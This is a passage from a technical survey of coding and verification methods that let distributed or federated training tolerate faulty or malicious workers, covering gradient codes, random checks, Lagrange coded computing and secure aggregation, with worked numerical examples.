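The server incurs this delay only once if the same workers stay Byzantine and it bars each one it catches from the rest of the training. There can then be at most s matches in the whole run, so the limit of 290 rounds covers all the steps together. Barring these workers also preserves the guarantee, because each expulsion reduces the number of Byzantine workers by as much as it reduces the size of the group. But if the attacker can take over different workers at each step, it can cause the full delay repeatedly. A permanent ban may also be too harsh for an honest machine with a single flipped bit, and if the server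 lets such machines return, some of the delay can recur.

### Workers with different data

Workers can be compared in pairs only if both have the same data. In a cyclic code, even honest workers send different messages, so a mismatch between two workers does not show that either is Byzantine. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) solves this by comparing sets of workers. The method works for any assignment in which every partial gradient has the same number of copies, r = s + u.

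The scheme uses a code in which the messages of any n − r + 1 workers give the full gradient. The server forms s + 1 sets of this size, which share n − r workers and differ in the remaining one, and decodes the gradient from each set. If all the results agree, they are correct. With only s sets, the attacker could choose errors for its s workers that shift every result equally. If two results differ, the server searches through partial sums as before, and each worker answers with its weighted sum restricted to the requested gradients.

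The three-worker code for one straggler shows how this works. The correct messages were 4, −1 and 5, for the partial gradients 2, 3 and 4. Worker 1 sent 10 instead of 4, and no decoder could tell which worker was lying. Now the server compares the result from workers 1 and 3, m₁ + m₃, with the result from workers 2 and 3, m₂ + 2m₃:

| Server asks for | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | m₁ + m₃ | m₂ + 2m₃ |
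|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ + g₂ + g₃ | 10 | −1 | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| g₁ + g₂ | 10 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| g₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| g₁ (by subtraction) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The two sets give different values for g₁, so the server computes it and gets 2. Workers 1 and 3 should both have contributed g₁/2 = 1. Worker 3 did, but worker 1's answers imply that it contributed 7, so worker 1 is Byzantine. The correct sum is 9. The server's one local computation replaces the third copy that an exact code would need.

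With this flexibility, the server may have to compute more gradients when u is above 1, up to s + 1 − u instead of the ⌊s/u⌋ needed when workers have identical data. For ten Byzantine workers and 12 copies, that is nine gradients instead of five. More workers also have to answer each question. With 100 workers and 11 copies, 91 take part in every match. Jain and colleagues do not address numerical accuracy, but the decoded results are equal only in exact arithmetic, so a practical version would need a threshold, as DRACO's cyclic decoder does.

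They also leave open whether extra copies could save more local computations. Rajesh and colleagues give a partial answer for a related problem, in which the server must recover every partial result and not just the sum. To force k local computations, an attacker needs uk Byzantine workers that all hold the same k parts of the data. In a cyclic assignment, neighbouring workers share only some of their parts, which limits k to

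(r + 1) / (u + n/M), rounded down,

where M is the number of parts. With ten Byzantine workers, 11 copies and as many parts as workers, the server never needs more than six local computations instead of ten. With twice as many parts, the limit is eight, and with five times as many, the advantage disappears.

For training, this saving is smaller than it looks because each computation can cover many examples. If 100 workers share 10,000 examples in 100 parts, six computations cover 600 examples. Dividing the data into single examples brings the limit back to ten computations, but these cover only ten examples. Rajesh and colleagues also reduce traffic by having one worker send each result while the others vote on it with one bit. For 100 parts, this cuts the number of full results the server receives from 1,100 to at most 109.

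### Random checks

Even s + 1 copies of each gradient are a lot of redundant work if attacks are rare. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya propose making extra copies only when needed. In their basic scheme, s + 1 workers compute each gradient. If the copies differ, s more workers compute that gradient, and a majority vote among the 2s + 1 copies gives the correct value and identifies the workers that sent wrong ones. The server removes those workers, so it needs the additional copies in at most s steps of the run. Unlike Hofmeister and colleagues' server, it computes no gradients itself.

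The randomized version saves much more computation. Normally only one worker computes each gradient, as in training without a code. After the messages arrive, the server decides at random, with probability q, to check the step by running the basic scheme on it. It must decide after they arrive because Byzantine workers would behave honestly if they knew a check was coming.

Suppose a worker cheats in each step with probability p, independently of the checks. The server catches it in a given step if it cheats and the server checks, which has probability qp. It escapes with probability 1 − qp, so the chance that it survives t steps is at most

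(1 − qp)ᵗ

If the worker cheats at every step and the server checks 5% of the steps, the chance of going undetected for 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the worker instead cheats at each step with probability 10%, the chance is 61%. However, cheating less often does not increase the total number of false gradients it can expect to send. The server has a 5% chance of catching each one, so on average 19 get through before it catches the worker.

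The cost is low, though not as low as the paper's measure suggests. Gupta and Vaidya define efficiency as the number of gradients used in the update divided by the number computed, and prove that its expected value is at least

1 − q × 2s/(2s + 1)

For q = 5% and s = 10, this average is 95%. But it weights all steps equally, although a checked step takes at least 11 times as much work as an unchecked one. In 20 steps, 19 need one computation per gradient and one needs 11, which makes 30 computations instead of 20. The total work is therefore 1.5 times that of unprotected training, apart from the few steps in which the server catches a Byzantine worker. This is still far less than in the basic scheme, which takes 11 times the work of unprotected training, or DRACO, which takes 21 times.

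Gupta and Vaidya also suggest that the server check outliers, or workers with a poor record, more often. It can also vary q during training, checking more often when the loss is high. Their rule weighs the computation spent on checks against the chance of a false update. If all ten Byzantine workers always cheat, it gives a q of about 91% at a loss of 2.3 and 10% at a loss of 0.1. Checking more often at high loss speeds up the early recovery from an attack, but a patient attacker can wait until the loss is low and checks are less frequent. The rule also needs a value for p, which the server does not know.

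### What gets through before detection

Random checks do not guarantee exact recovery, because false gradients enter the model until the server has caught every worker that sends them. If ten workers each send a false gradient independently in one step out of ten, 65% of the steps contain at least one. If the server checks 5% of the steps, about 62% of all steps still produce a false update.

Gupta and Vaidya still call their scheme exact, meaning that the model eventually reaches a minimum of the loss. They argue that the server sooner or later expels every worker that keeps cheating, and gradient descent then converges from wherever the model is. This is convincing for a convex loss, but a neural network's loss has many minima, and the attack may determine which one the model reaches. One enormous gradient could also push the parameters so far that training cannot recover. The server can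 limit this damage by combining the checks with a robust aggregation rule, as Gupta and Vaidya propose. It can also go back to a saved copy of the model after it catches a cheating worker, though it may not know how long that worker had been cheating.

A worker that behaves honestly until the final step and then cheats has a 95% chance of success when q is 5%, and no later steps remain to repair the damage. The server would have to check all of the last steps to prevent this. Rare attacks can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain input triggers. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points are enough for this and that probabilistic checks could miss them.

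### Audits, referees and statistical tests

Donaghy and colleagues therefore want outsiders to check every step of their model's training after it finishes. No ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, so many independent auditors would each certify single steps. An auditor has to process the same text in the same order as the original cluster, but normal data-loading software may change the order when the number of machines changes. In this run, the order does not depend on the number of machines, and each random number depends only on a seed and its position in the sequence.

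Such an audit catches every false step only if the auditors check every step. If they picked steps at random, about 37% of the steps would remain unchecked after as many audits as there are steps, and 0.7% after five times as many. Assigning steps to auditors would avoid these gaps. Assigning a second auditor to each step would also help, since auditors can lie. An audit after the fact can reveal a false gradient but, unlike a code, cannot keep it out of the model.

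The refereed delegation of Arun and colleagues settles disputes much like the envelope game, but its search ends at one operation within a training step instead of one training example. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described the idea for ordinary computer programs in a 2013 paper. The hashes also prevent a company from changing its results later, because it sends them before it knows which results the referee will examine. At least two companies must do the full training, which at least doubles the computation, but a cryptographic proof of correct training would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

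Proof-of-learning is a spot check that takes less computation, because a verifier reruns only the stretches of training where the parameters changed most. The method relies on honest training usually changing them little at a time, and researchers have since demonstrated practical attacks on it. A worker who can predict what will be checked could cheat elsewhere, which is why the server in the randomized scheme must keep its checks secret.

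*SENTINEL* (2026) detects false messages without recomputation in pipeline training, where each worker runs only some of the network's layers and passes its results to the next. A verifier keeps running averages of these results and of the gradients at each layer, and flags workers whose messages differ too much from them. The averages adapt as training progresses, but they need a warm-up phase in which all workers are honest. These tests take far less computation than recomputing gradients, but they only check whether a message looks normal, so they have the same weakness as a robust rule against small, coordinated shifts. They may be most useful for choosing which workers to check by exact recomputation, with some workers chosen at random so that an attacker cannot avoid checks by looking normal.

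## Encoding the data instead of the gradients

In the codes described so far, workers compute gradients on unmixed data, and the redundancy comes from repeating that work. A server can sometimes get the same protection with much less computation by mixing the data before training starts. Each worker stores a mixture of several parts of the data and runs its usual computation on the mixture.

The proof that every partial gradient needs 2s + 1 workers does not apply here, because it relies on most workers' messages being independent of a given part of the data. When the data are mixed, every message can depend on every part, even though each worker processes only one small block.

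The server can use a result computed on a mixture of data points only if a known formula relates it to the results for the individual points. Multiplying x₁ + x₂ by w gives wx₁ + wx₂, the sum of the results for x₁ and x₂. Squaring also works, because (x₁ + zx₂)² is a polynomial in z whose coefficients include x₁² and x₂². But no formula relates a neural network's gradient on a blend of two photographs to its gradients on the originals. Exact data encoding therefore works only for models whose gradients have a simple algebraic form.

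### Linear models in two rounds

*Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Data, Song and Diggavi, 2019) presents a method for generalized linear models. (Data is the first author's surname.) In these models, the loss on an example depends on its features only through one weighted sum, with the parameters as the weights. Linear and logistic regression are examples.

Let X be a table with one row for each of N examples and one column for each of d features, and let w be the list of d parameters. The weighted sums are the entries of Xw, and the gradient is

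Xᵀℓ′(Xw)

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to each weighted sum. Each training step has two rounds:

1. The server sends w, the workers compute Xw between them, and the server corrects the false answers.
2. The server applies ℓ′ to the N corrected numbers and sends out the result. The workers multiply it by Xᵀ, and the server corrects their answers again.

The workers only multiply and add. The server evaluates the nonlinear function ℓ′ itself, using a short formula for each example, so the method is exact even for logistic regression, where ℓ′ is not a polynomial.

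A small case with five workers, one of them Byzantine, shows how the code works. The server takes the rows of X three at a time. Workers 1, 2 and 3 each store one of the rows x₁, x₂ and x₃, worker 4 stores x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and worker 5 stores x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. If the three weighted sums are 2, 3 and 1, the correct messages are 2, 3, 1, 6 and 11. Suppose worker 2 sends 10 instead of 3. The server computes two checks, which are both zero when all workers are honest:

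- m₁ + m₂ + m₃ − m₄ = 2 + 10 + 1 − 6 = 7
- m₁ + 2m₂ + 3m₃ − m₅ = 2 + 20 + 3 − 11 = 14

Their ratio is 2, so worker 2 sent the false message, which is 7 too large. If worker 4 had sent the false message instead, only the first check would have failed, and if worker 5 had, only the second would have. In general, the server needs 2s checks, and each group contains n − 2s rows.

A large table has many such groups, but the same workers are Byzantine in all of them. As in DRACO's cyclic decoder, the server therefore combines the checks from all groups with random weights and searches for the Byzantine workers only once.

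The attacker may control different workers at each step, but Data and colleagues assume that it cannot change the data the workers store. Otherwise it could corrupt a few workers' data at a time until no defence was possible.

### Storage, work and traffic

Each group of n − 2s rows becomes n stored rows. The server also has to encode the columns of X for the second round, so the workers store

2n / (n − 2s)

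times as much data as the original table contains. This depends only on the share of Byzantine workers, whereas DRACO's 2s + 1 grows with their number. With 1,000 workers, 100 of them Byzantine, the factor is 2.5 for encoded data and 201 for DRACO.

The computation grows even less. Training without a code also multiplies by X and then by Xᵀ, so the code increases the work by a factor of n/(n − 2s), half the storage factor. For 100 workers:

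| Byzantine workers | Storage, encoded data | Work, encoded data | Storage and work, DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 21 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 41 |
| 33 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 67 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 81 |
| 49 | 100 | 50 | 99 |

The advantage is very large when a moderate share of workers is Byzantine and mostly disappears as the share nears one half. The storage factor for a single multiplication is at least n/(n − 2s), because any n − 2s workers must hold enough to determine the whole product. Data et al. therefore cannot be right to suggest that an ordinary Reed–Solomon code would keep storage constant even near one half, with slower decoding.

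Encoding takes up to about 2s + 1 times as long as distributing the raw data, but the server does it only once and can encode new examples as they arrive. The same code also protects coordinate descent, a training method that updates only a few parameters at a time.

Traffic can be a bigger problem, because the first round produces a number for every example. Each worker sends (N + d)/(n − 2s) numbers per step instead of d. With 160,000 examples, 500 parameters and 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, that is about 2,000 numbers instead of 500. The server must also send each worker 160,500 numbers instead of 500. The method suits problems with roughly as many features as examples much better than problems with few features and many examples.

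### Lagrange coded computing

*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) needed only one round and covered any computation that is a polynomial in the data. The method divides the data into K blocks, X₁ to X_K. The server then uses Lagrange interpolation to find the polynomial u(z) of degree K − 1 for which u(1) = X₁, u(2) = X₂ and so on. Each worker receives the value of u at another point, which is a mixture of all K blocks and is the size of one block.

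Let f be the function to be computed on every block. Worker j applies f to its mixture as if it were ordinary data. The result is a value of the polynomial f(u(z)), whose degree is (K − 1) times the degree of f. The server reconstructs this polynomial and evaluates it at 1, 2, …, K to get f(X₁) to f(X_K).

A polynomial of degree D is determined by D + 1 correct values, and correcting s false values takes 2s more. The number of workers must therefore satisfy

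n ≥ (K − 1) × deg f + 2s + 1

Each straggler adds one to the right-hand side.

With four blocks, a function of degree 2 and two Byzantine workers, the polynomial u has degree 3 and f(u(z)) has degree 6, so the server needs 7 + 4 = 11 evaluations. Plain repetition would need five copies of each block, or 20 evaluations. Tolerating a third Byzantine worker takes two more evaluations with the Lagrange code and eight more with repetition. Yu and colleagues draw the same contrast with DRACO, which multiplies the work by 2s + 1 because it does not use the algebraic structure of the gradient.

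Comparing the two formulas shows that the Lagrange code needs fewer workers than repetition only if the degree of f is below 2s + 1, which means degree 1 or 2 when there is one Byzantine worker. A network with ten layers that each square their inputs would be a polynomial of degree 1,024, and repetition would need fewer workers unless at least 512 were Byzantine. For functions that are linear in each of their inputs, such as the product of two matrices, Yu and colleagues prove that no scheme that mixes the data linearly can use fewer workers than the better of the two methods.

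Linear regression suits this method well. Its gradient is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), where y holds the target values. The server computes Xᵀy once and has the workers compute XᵀXw, which has degree 2 in the data. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the data can have up to 40 blocks, so the workers do 100/40 = 2.5 times the work of uncoded training. The storage factor is also 2.5, the same as for the two-round method, but the work factor is twice that method's. In return, each worker sends only d numbers per step, however many examples there are.

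Yu and colleagues tested linear regression with 40 workers on Amazon's cloud. The Lagrange code was 2.4 to 4.3 times as fast as gradient coding. It was about as fast as a two-round scheme when there were nearly as many features as examples, and up to 12.7 times as fast with 160,000 examples and 500 features. These tests covered only stragglers, so they show how much time the second round adds but not how well the code withstands attacks.

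### The Berlekamp–Welch decoder

The answers in the Lagrange scheme form a Reed–Solomon codeword, so the server can correct them with a standard decoder. The Berlekamp–Welch method turns the search for false values into one system of linear equations.

Suppose there are two blocks, the numbers 2 and 3, and the workers compute squares. Then u(z) = z + 1, because u(1) = 2 and u(2) = 3. With one Byzantine worker, the server needs (2 − 1) × 2 + 3 = 5 workers, and it gives them the points 3 to 7. The worker at point 5 sends a false answer:

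| Point z | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Correct answer | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 |
| Answer sent | 16 | 25 | 0 | 49 | 64 |

Let P(z) be the polynomial that the server wants, and let E(z) be a polynomial that is zero at the points of the Byzantine workers. If yⱼ is the answer sent from point zⱼ, then

P(zⱼ)E(zⱼ) = yⱼE(zⱼ)

holds for every worker. For an honest worker, yⱼ equals P(zⱼ). For a Byzantine worker, both sides are zero whatever it sends. The server knows neither P nor E, and their product would make the equations nonlinear. It therefore treats the product as a single unknown polynomial Q(z) = P(z)E(z), which makes every equation linear.

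In the example, E(z) has the form z − e, and Q(z) has degree 3 and four unknown coefficients. Five answers give five equations for the five unknowns, and the solution is

E(z) = z − 5 and Q(z) = z³ − 3z² − 9z − 5

The root of E shows that the answer from point 5 is false. Dividing Q by E gives P(z) = z² + 2z + 1. Its values at 1 and 2 are 4 and 9, the squares of the two original numbers.

For s Byzantine workers, E has s unknown coefficients and Q has deg P + s + 1 of them, for a total of deg P + 2s + 1. This equals the number of workers the threshold requires. If fewer than s workers lie, the equations can have several solutions, but Q/E is the same polynomial in all of them.

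### Finite fields, overflow and ill-conditioning

Yu and colleagues designed their code for finite fields, in which arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p. With p = 11, for example, 7 + 6 is 2, and 1/3 is 4 because 3 × 4 = 12 wraps around to 1. Nothing is rounded, so honest workers with the same task get exactly the same result.

But training data are not elements of a finite field, so the server has to scale them up, round them to whole numbers and convert the results back. A result too large for the field wraps around and becomes meaningless, which is called overflow. Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr explain in *Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (2020) why this problem gets worse as data sets grow. A gradient sums contributions from all the examples, so more examples produce larger sums, and the server must store each number less precisely to avoid overflow.

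This limits precision. Suppose p is about 2³¹, so that the product of two field elements fits into a 64-bit word. Results must then stay below about 2³⁰ in absolute value to leave room for negative values. In the worst case, a sum of a thousand products leaves about 10 bits for each factor, and a sum of a million products leaves 5.

Floating-point numbers avoid overflow but bring back rounding errors, which interpolation can magnify. In the five-worker example, the server could compute P(1) from the answers at points 3, 4 and 6 as 5 × 16 − 5 × 25 + 49 = 4, so an error in either of the first two answers grows fivefold. For a polynomial of degree 20 with known values at 1, 2, …, 21, the formula for the value at 0 multiplies one of the known values by 352,716, which can magnify a rounding error enough to make most of the seven digits of a 32-bit number unreliable.

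Yu and colleagues got correct gradients in their experiments without a finite field, but larger systems need better evaluation points. Soleymani and colleagues spaced the workers' points equally around the complex unit circle, as in DRACO's cyclic code. In their matrix multiplication tests, this version was more accurate than the finite-field code with the same number of bits per number. They left the handling of malicious workers to future work.

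*Robust Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (Borah and Harshan, 2025) filled that gap by showing that the workers' answers form codewords of a Fourier code, so the server can use a Fourier decoder to find false answers. Chebyshev points, the cosines of evenly spaced angles, are another option. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (Borah, Harshan and Sharma, 2026) reports that the magnification can grow exponentially with the number of stragglers for points on the circle, but only polynomially for Chebyshev points.

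### The probability of accusing the wrong worker

Better points reduce rounding noise but do not remove it. *On Securing Analog Lagrange Coded Computing from Colluding Adversaries* (2024) finds that the noise most affects the part of the Fourier decoder that locates the Byzantine workers. When the noise is small, the chance of a mistake is about 2s times the chance of confusing a Byzantine worker with one of its neighbours on the circle.

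Borah and colleagues analyse the same problem for Chebyshev points. With noise, the location polynomial is no longer exactly zero at the Byzantine workers' points, so the server evaluates it at every worker's point and flags the s workers with the smallest values. The server makes a mistake if any honest worker's value is smaller than a Byzantine worker's. Adding up the probabilities of this for every pair of an honest and a Byzantine worker gives an upper bound on the probability of flagging at least one honest worker. With three Byzantine workers among 21, there are 18 × 3 = 54 pairs.

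They estimate the chance for an honest worker i with an expression of the form

exp(−cDᵢ/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the rounding noise and c can be treated roughly as a constant. Dᵢ is the product of the squared distances between worker i's point and the points of all the Byzantine workers. If the expression gives 1%, halving the variance lowers it to 0.01%. An honest worker is in most danger when its point is close to those of Byzantine workers.

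Chebyshev points are crowded at the ends of their range. With 21 workers, the squared distance between neighbours is about 0.022 in the middle and 0.0005 at the ends, so mistakes are much more likely there. Borah and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming that the server can identify the unreliable workers, for example from their past behaviour. With 12 unreliable workers among 21, the assignment that best reduces the risk spreads them out and mostly skips every second point near the ends. The best assignment for keeping the data private instead puts 11 of the 12 next to one another, so the assignment used has to be a compromise. In open training, newcomers have no record, so the server would have to treat every worker as unreliable and could not use this method.

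Because the same workers are Byzantine in every entry of the answer, the server can also search for them jointly across many entries, as Borah and Harshan do. This helps most when there are as many Byzantine workers as the code can correct. They also found that colluding attackers cause the most false accusations when not all of them send false values.

### Smooth curves for general functions

Algebraic codes can't handle most neural networks, but a server that accepts approximate answers can rely on the smoothness of the function being computed instead. *General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) introduced such a scheme for Byzantine workers, with proofs for functions of one variable. *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, October 2026) extended the theory to functions with many inputs and outputs.

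The method resembles the Lagrange code, with smooth curves in place of polynomials:

1. The server draws a smooth curve that passes through or close to the K inputs.
2. It gives each of the n workers one of n evenly spaced points on the curve.
3. Each honest worker applies the function f to its point. If f is smooth, the correct answers also lie on a smooth curve.
4. The server fits a smooth curve to all n answers, including the false ones, and reads off its values at the positions of the original inputs.

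Both curves are smoothing splines, which consist of cubic pieces joined smoothly. In the last step, the server chooses the curve v that minimizes

average of ‖v(zⱼ) − yⱼ‖² + λ∫‖v″(z)‖²dz

where yⱼ is the answer from the worker at position zⱼ. The first term rewards closeness to the answers, and the second penalizes bending. A larger λ makes the curve stiffer, so a few false answers cannot bend it far. The server never tries to find out who sent them. Its work grows only in proportion to n + K, while the error-locating step of ApproxIFER, an earlier approximate method, takes time on the order of n³ for each output with standard solvers.

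A stiff curve also fits the correct answers less well. Apart from constants and a small term that shrinks as n⁻³, the bound on the mean squared error is

λ^(3/4) + (s/n)²λ^(−1/2)

The first term is the error from too much smoothing, and the second is the attacker's influence. They are equal when λ = (s/n)^(8/5), which gives a worst-case error on the order of

(s/n)^(6/5)

If the number of Byzantine workers is fixed, increasing the number of workers tenfold reduces this bound by a factor of about 16. The bound goes to zero only if s grows more slowly than n, so adding workers does not help if 10% of them are always Byzantine.

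Moradi and colleagues prove that their decoder has this limitation. Each value the server reads off the curve is a weighted sum of the n answers, whose weights add up to 1. Some group of s workers must therefore carry at least s/n of the total weight. If answers can range from −T to T, an attacker who controls that group can cause a mean squared error of at least (T²/K)(s/n)². The 2025 paper shows more generally that when a fixed share of workers is Byzantine, there are functions for which no smooth encoder and decoder can make the error vanish.

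That result does not apply to a majority vote, because a vote does not use smooth curves. The server could give each input to n/K workers and take a vote, which is exact if n is at least K(2s + 1). With ten inputs and 1,000 workers, this tolerates 49 Byzantine workers with no error. If K stays fixed and s grows more slowly than n, a large enough cluster always meets this condition. The spline method is therefore most useful when there are too many Byzantine workers or too many inputs for a vote, or when honest answers differ slightly because of rounding.

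Moradi and colleagues tested the method on the function x sin(x) and on LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each test had ten inputs, and the attacker corrupted the workers closest to the positions where the server reads its results. The error fell at least as fast as the theory predicts. But the network was already trained, and the workers only computed its predictions, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the method would perform in training.

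Gradients are a harder case for two reasons. First, the proof assumes that false answers stay within a fixed range. This suits probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but gradients have no such limit unless the server imposes one. Second, the proof requires the computed function to have bounded first and second derivatives. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradients of such a network can jump when a change in the data switches a unit on or off, so the guarantee does not cover them.

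## Clients that hold their own data

In federated learning, phones, hospitals or companies train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client computes an update from its own records, either a gradient or the change in the model after some local training, and sends it to the server. Only one client can compute each partial gradient, because nobody else has the data. This is a repetition code with one copy, and its minimum distance of 1 is too small even to detect an error. In the first example of an attack, the partial gradients were 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2. If the fifth client sends 7 instead of 2, no decoder can detect the attack, because an honest client with unusual data might also send 7.

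### When the clients' data overlap

Clients with different data can still have the same best parameters. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) aim to find parameters that minimize the honest clients' total loss, rather than to recover the true gradient. For convex, differentiable losses, they prove that a server can do this with s Byzantine clients among n if and only if any n − 2s honest clients have the same best parameters as all the honest clients together. They call this condition 2t-redundancy, and later papers call it 2f-redundancy, where t and f both equal s.

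Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and each of four clients has data that fix one combination of them:

- Client 1's data fit best when a = 2.
- Client 2's data fit best when b = 1.
- Client 3's data fit best when a + b = 3.
- Client 4's data fit best when a − b = 1.

No client can find both parameters alone, but any two together get a = 2 and b = 1. With s = 1, n − 2s is 2, so the condition holds. If client 4 is Byzantine and reports a − b = 4, the server looks for three clients whose pairs all give the same parameters. Only clients 1, 2 and 3 qualify, so the server finds the right parameters.

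Now suppose client 3's data also show only that a = 2, and client 4 reports b = 5. The data of clients 1 and 3 are consistent with both b = 1 and b = 5, so the server cannot tell whether client 2 or client 4 is lying. The general proof uses the same ambiguity, as did the proof of the 2s + 1 bound. Gupta and Vaidya compare their condition to a code's minimum distance of 2s + 1. In an MDS code with that distance, any n − 2s correct positions determine the whole codeword.

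Few real applications meet the condition exactly. It requires the best parameters for the whole group to be the best for every honest client, so a single hospital whose patients need a different model violates it. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) states that the condition holds trivially if all clients' data come from the same distribution. This is true of the expected loss, but losses computed on finite samples still have slightly different minima. A relaxed condition allows small differences and guarantees parameters close to the best ones. In large neural networks, one set of parameters may fit every client's data, but parameters that fit n − 2s clients can still fail on the rest.

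The algorithm in the proof is also impractical because the server collects every client's entire loss function and searches through sets of clients. In linear regression, a client's loss function reveals a lot about its data. Gupta and Vaidya also describe a method that needs only gradients, but it requires further assumptions about the losses.

### Copying data between clients

Clients could create the missing redundancy by sharing copies of their data. If 2s + 1 clients hold each record, all the exact codes work again, but the clients lose the privacy that was the reason for federated learning. With 100 clients and s = 5, each client would have to give its records to ten others. If it chose them at random, there would be a 42% chance that at least one was Byzantine. If the server can ask follow-up questions, s + 1 copies are enough, but each client would still have to give its records to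 five others, and the server would need some of the raw data to settle disputes.

Clients could safely share a public data set, and the server could check their gradients on it. The check would not cover gradients on private data, so a Byzantine client could send correct gradients for the public data and false ones for its private data.

### Secret shares form a codeword

Even when clients share only their updates, a server can often reconstruct private training examples from the gradients. Secure aggregation therefore reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. The masks also hide false updates, and the server can't compute a median or a trimmed mean without seeing the individual updates.

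Secret sharing gets around this. To hide a number w, a client chooses a polynomial

f(x) = w + r₁x + … + r_c xᶜ

with random coefficients r₁ to r_c, and sends the value f(j) to client j. In a finite field, any c clients who pool their shares learn nothing about w, while any c + 1 can compute it. The n shares are values of a low-degree polynomial, so they form a Reed–Solomon codeword. If some clients later misreport their shares, the server can correct the errors. The redundancy now comes from clients holding shares of one another's updates, and nobody repeats a gradient computation.

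### BREA

So, Güler and Avestimehr (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, built the first single-server scheme of this kind, called BREA. Each training step has six stages:

1. Each client rounds its update to multiples of 1/q and converts the entries to elements of a finite field. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.
2. It splits every entry into n secret shares and sends one to each client. It also publishes a commitment to each coefficient of its polynomials, which is a fixed number raised to the power of that coefficient. The other clients can use the commitments to check that their shares lie on the same polynomial, but they cannot feasibly compute the coefficients.
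3. For every pair of clients j and k, each client computes the squared distance between its shares of their two updates and sends this single number to the server.
4. The server decodes the true squared distances between the updates.
5. It runs multi-Krum on these distances and announces the m clients whose updates it accepts.
6. Each client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the result. The server decodes the sum of the accepted updates and changes the model.

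An example with six clients and c = 1 shows how the third and fourth stages work, using ordinary whole numbers. Client 1 hides its update, 4, in the polynomial 4 + 3x, and client 2 hides its update, 7, in 7 + x. Client 4 is Byzantine and reports a false distance.

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of client 1's update | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| Share of client 2's update | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
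| Correct squared distance | 1 | 1 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 |
| Sent to the server | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 49 | 81 |

The correct distances are values of (3 − 2x)² = 9 − 12x + 4x². This polynomial has three coefficients, so six distances are enough to correct the false one. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 9, the true squared distance between 4 and 7.

Squaring doubles the degree of the polynomials to 2c. To decode with s false answers and t clients that drop out, the server needs n to be at least 2c + 1 + 2s + t. Multi-Krum requires n ≥ 2s + m + 3. Together, the two conditions are

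n ≥ 2s + 1 + max(m + 2, t + 2c)

So and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 40 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, with c = 7 and m = 13. These values meet the condition only if at most one client drops out. BREA reached about the same accuracy as plain averaging without an attack, while plain averaging diverged under attack. But the Byzantine clients sent random vectors, which are much easier to recognize as outliers than small, coordinated shifts.

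Each of the n clients has to send every other client a share as long as the full gradient of length d, about n × d numbers per step, and compute distances for about n²/2 pairs of vectors. The server receives on the order of n³ distances. A generalized version packs many distances into one polynomial, which reduces what the server receives to the order of n².

BREA also reveals more to the server than the distances. In the example, the server learns the whole polynomial 9 − 12x + 4x², whose middle coefficient, −12, is twice the product of the difference between the updates (3) and the difference between the random coefficients (−2). With real updates, the server learns similar information about every pair of clients.

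### ByzSecAgg

Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, in *ByzSecAgg*, remove this leak and shorten the shares. Each client cuts its update into K pieces, w₁ to w_K, and uses them as the first K coefficients of one polynomial:

F(x) = w₁ + w₂x + … + w_K xᴷ⁻¹ + random terms

The random terms have the powers xᴷ to xᴷ⁺ᶜ⁻¹. A share is then only as long as one piece, d/K entries. But squaring the difference between two such polynomials no longer gives the distance between the updates, because it mixes the pieces. Each client therefore sends shares of a second polynomial, with the pieces in reverse order. For two pieces u and v, leaving out the random terms, the product is

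(u + vx)(v + ux) = uv + (u² + v²)x + uvx²

The coefficient of x is the squared length. In general, it is the coefficient of xᴷ⁻¹, and the random terms don't affect it.

The protocol then continues as follows:

1. Before sending any shares, each client publishes commitments to its pieces and random terms. The others check both rounds of shares against them, so a client can't use one update in the first round and another in the second.
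2. Each client also shares random polynomials whose coefficient of xᴷ⁻¹ is zero.
3. For each pair of clients, every client takes the differences between their shares in both rounds, multiplies the two differences together as an inner product, adds its shares of the random polynomials, and sends the result to the server.
4. The server decodes a polynomial of degree 2(K + c − 1). The added randomness hides every coefficient except the squared distance.
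5. The server runs multi-Krum and decodes the sum of the accepted updates, as in BREA.

The threshold is

n ≥ 2s + t + max(2K + 2c − 1, m + 3)

so a larger K means shorter messages but leaves less room for Byzantine clients, collusion and dropouts. Take 1,000 clients and an image network with 21.8 million parameters. Let 100 clients be Byzantine, up to 100 collude and up to 200 drop out. K can then be as high as 200, and the formulas in the paper give these amounts of communication per step:

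| Numbers to send | BREA | ByzSecAgg |
|---|---|---|
| By each client | 21.8 billion | 220 million |
| To the server, in total | 6.8 billion | 450 million |
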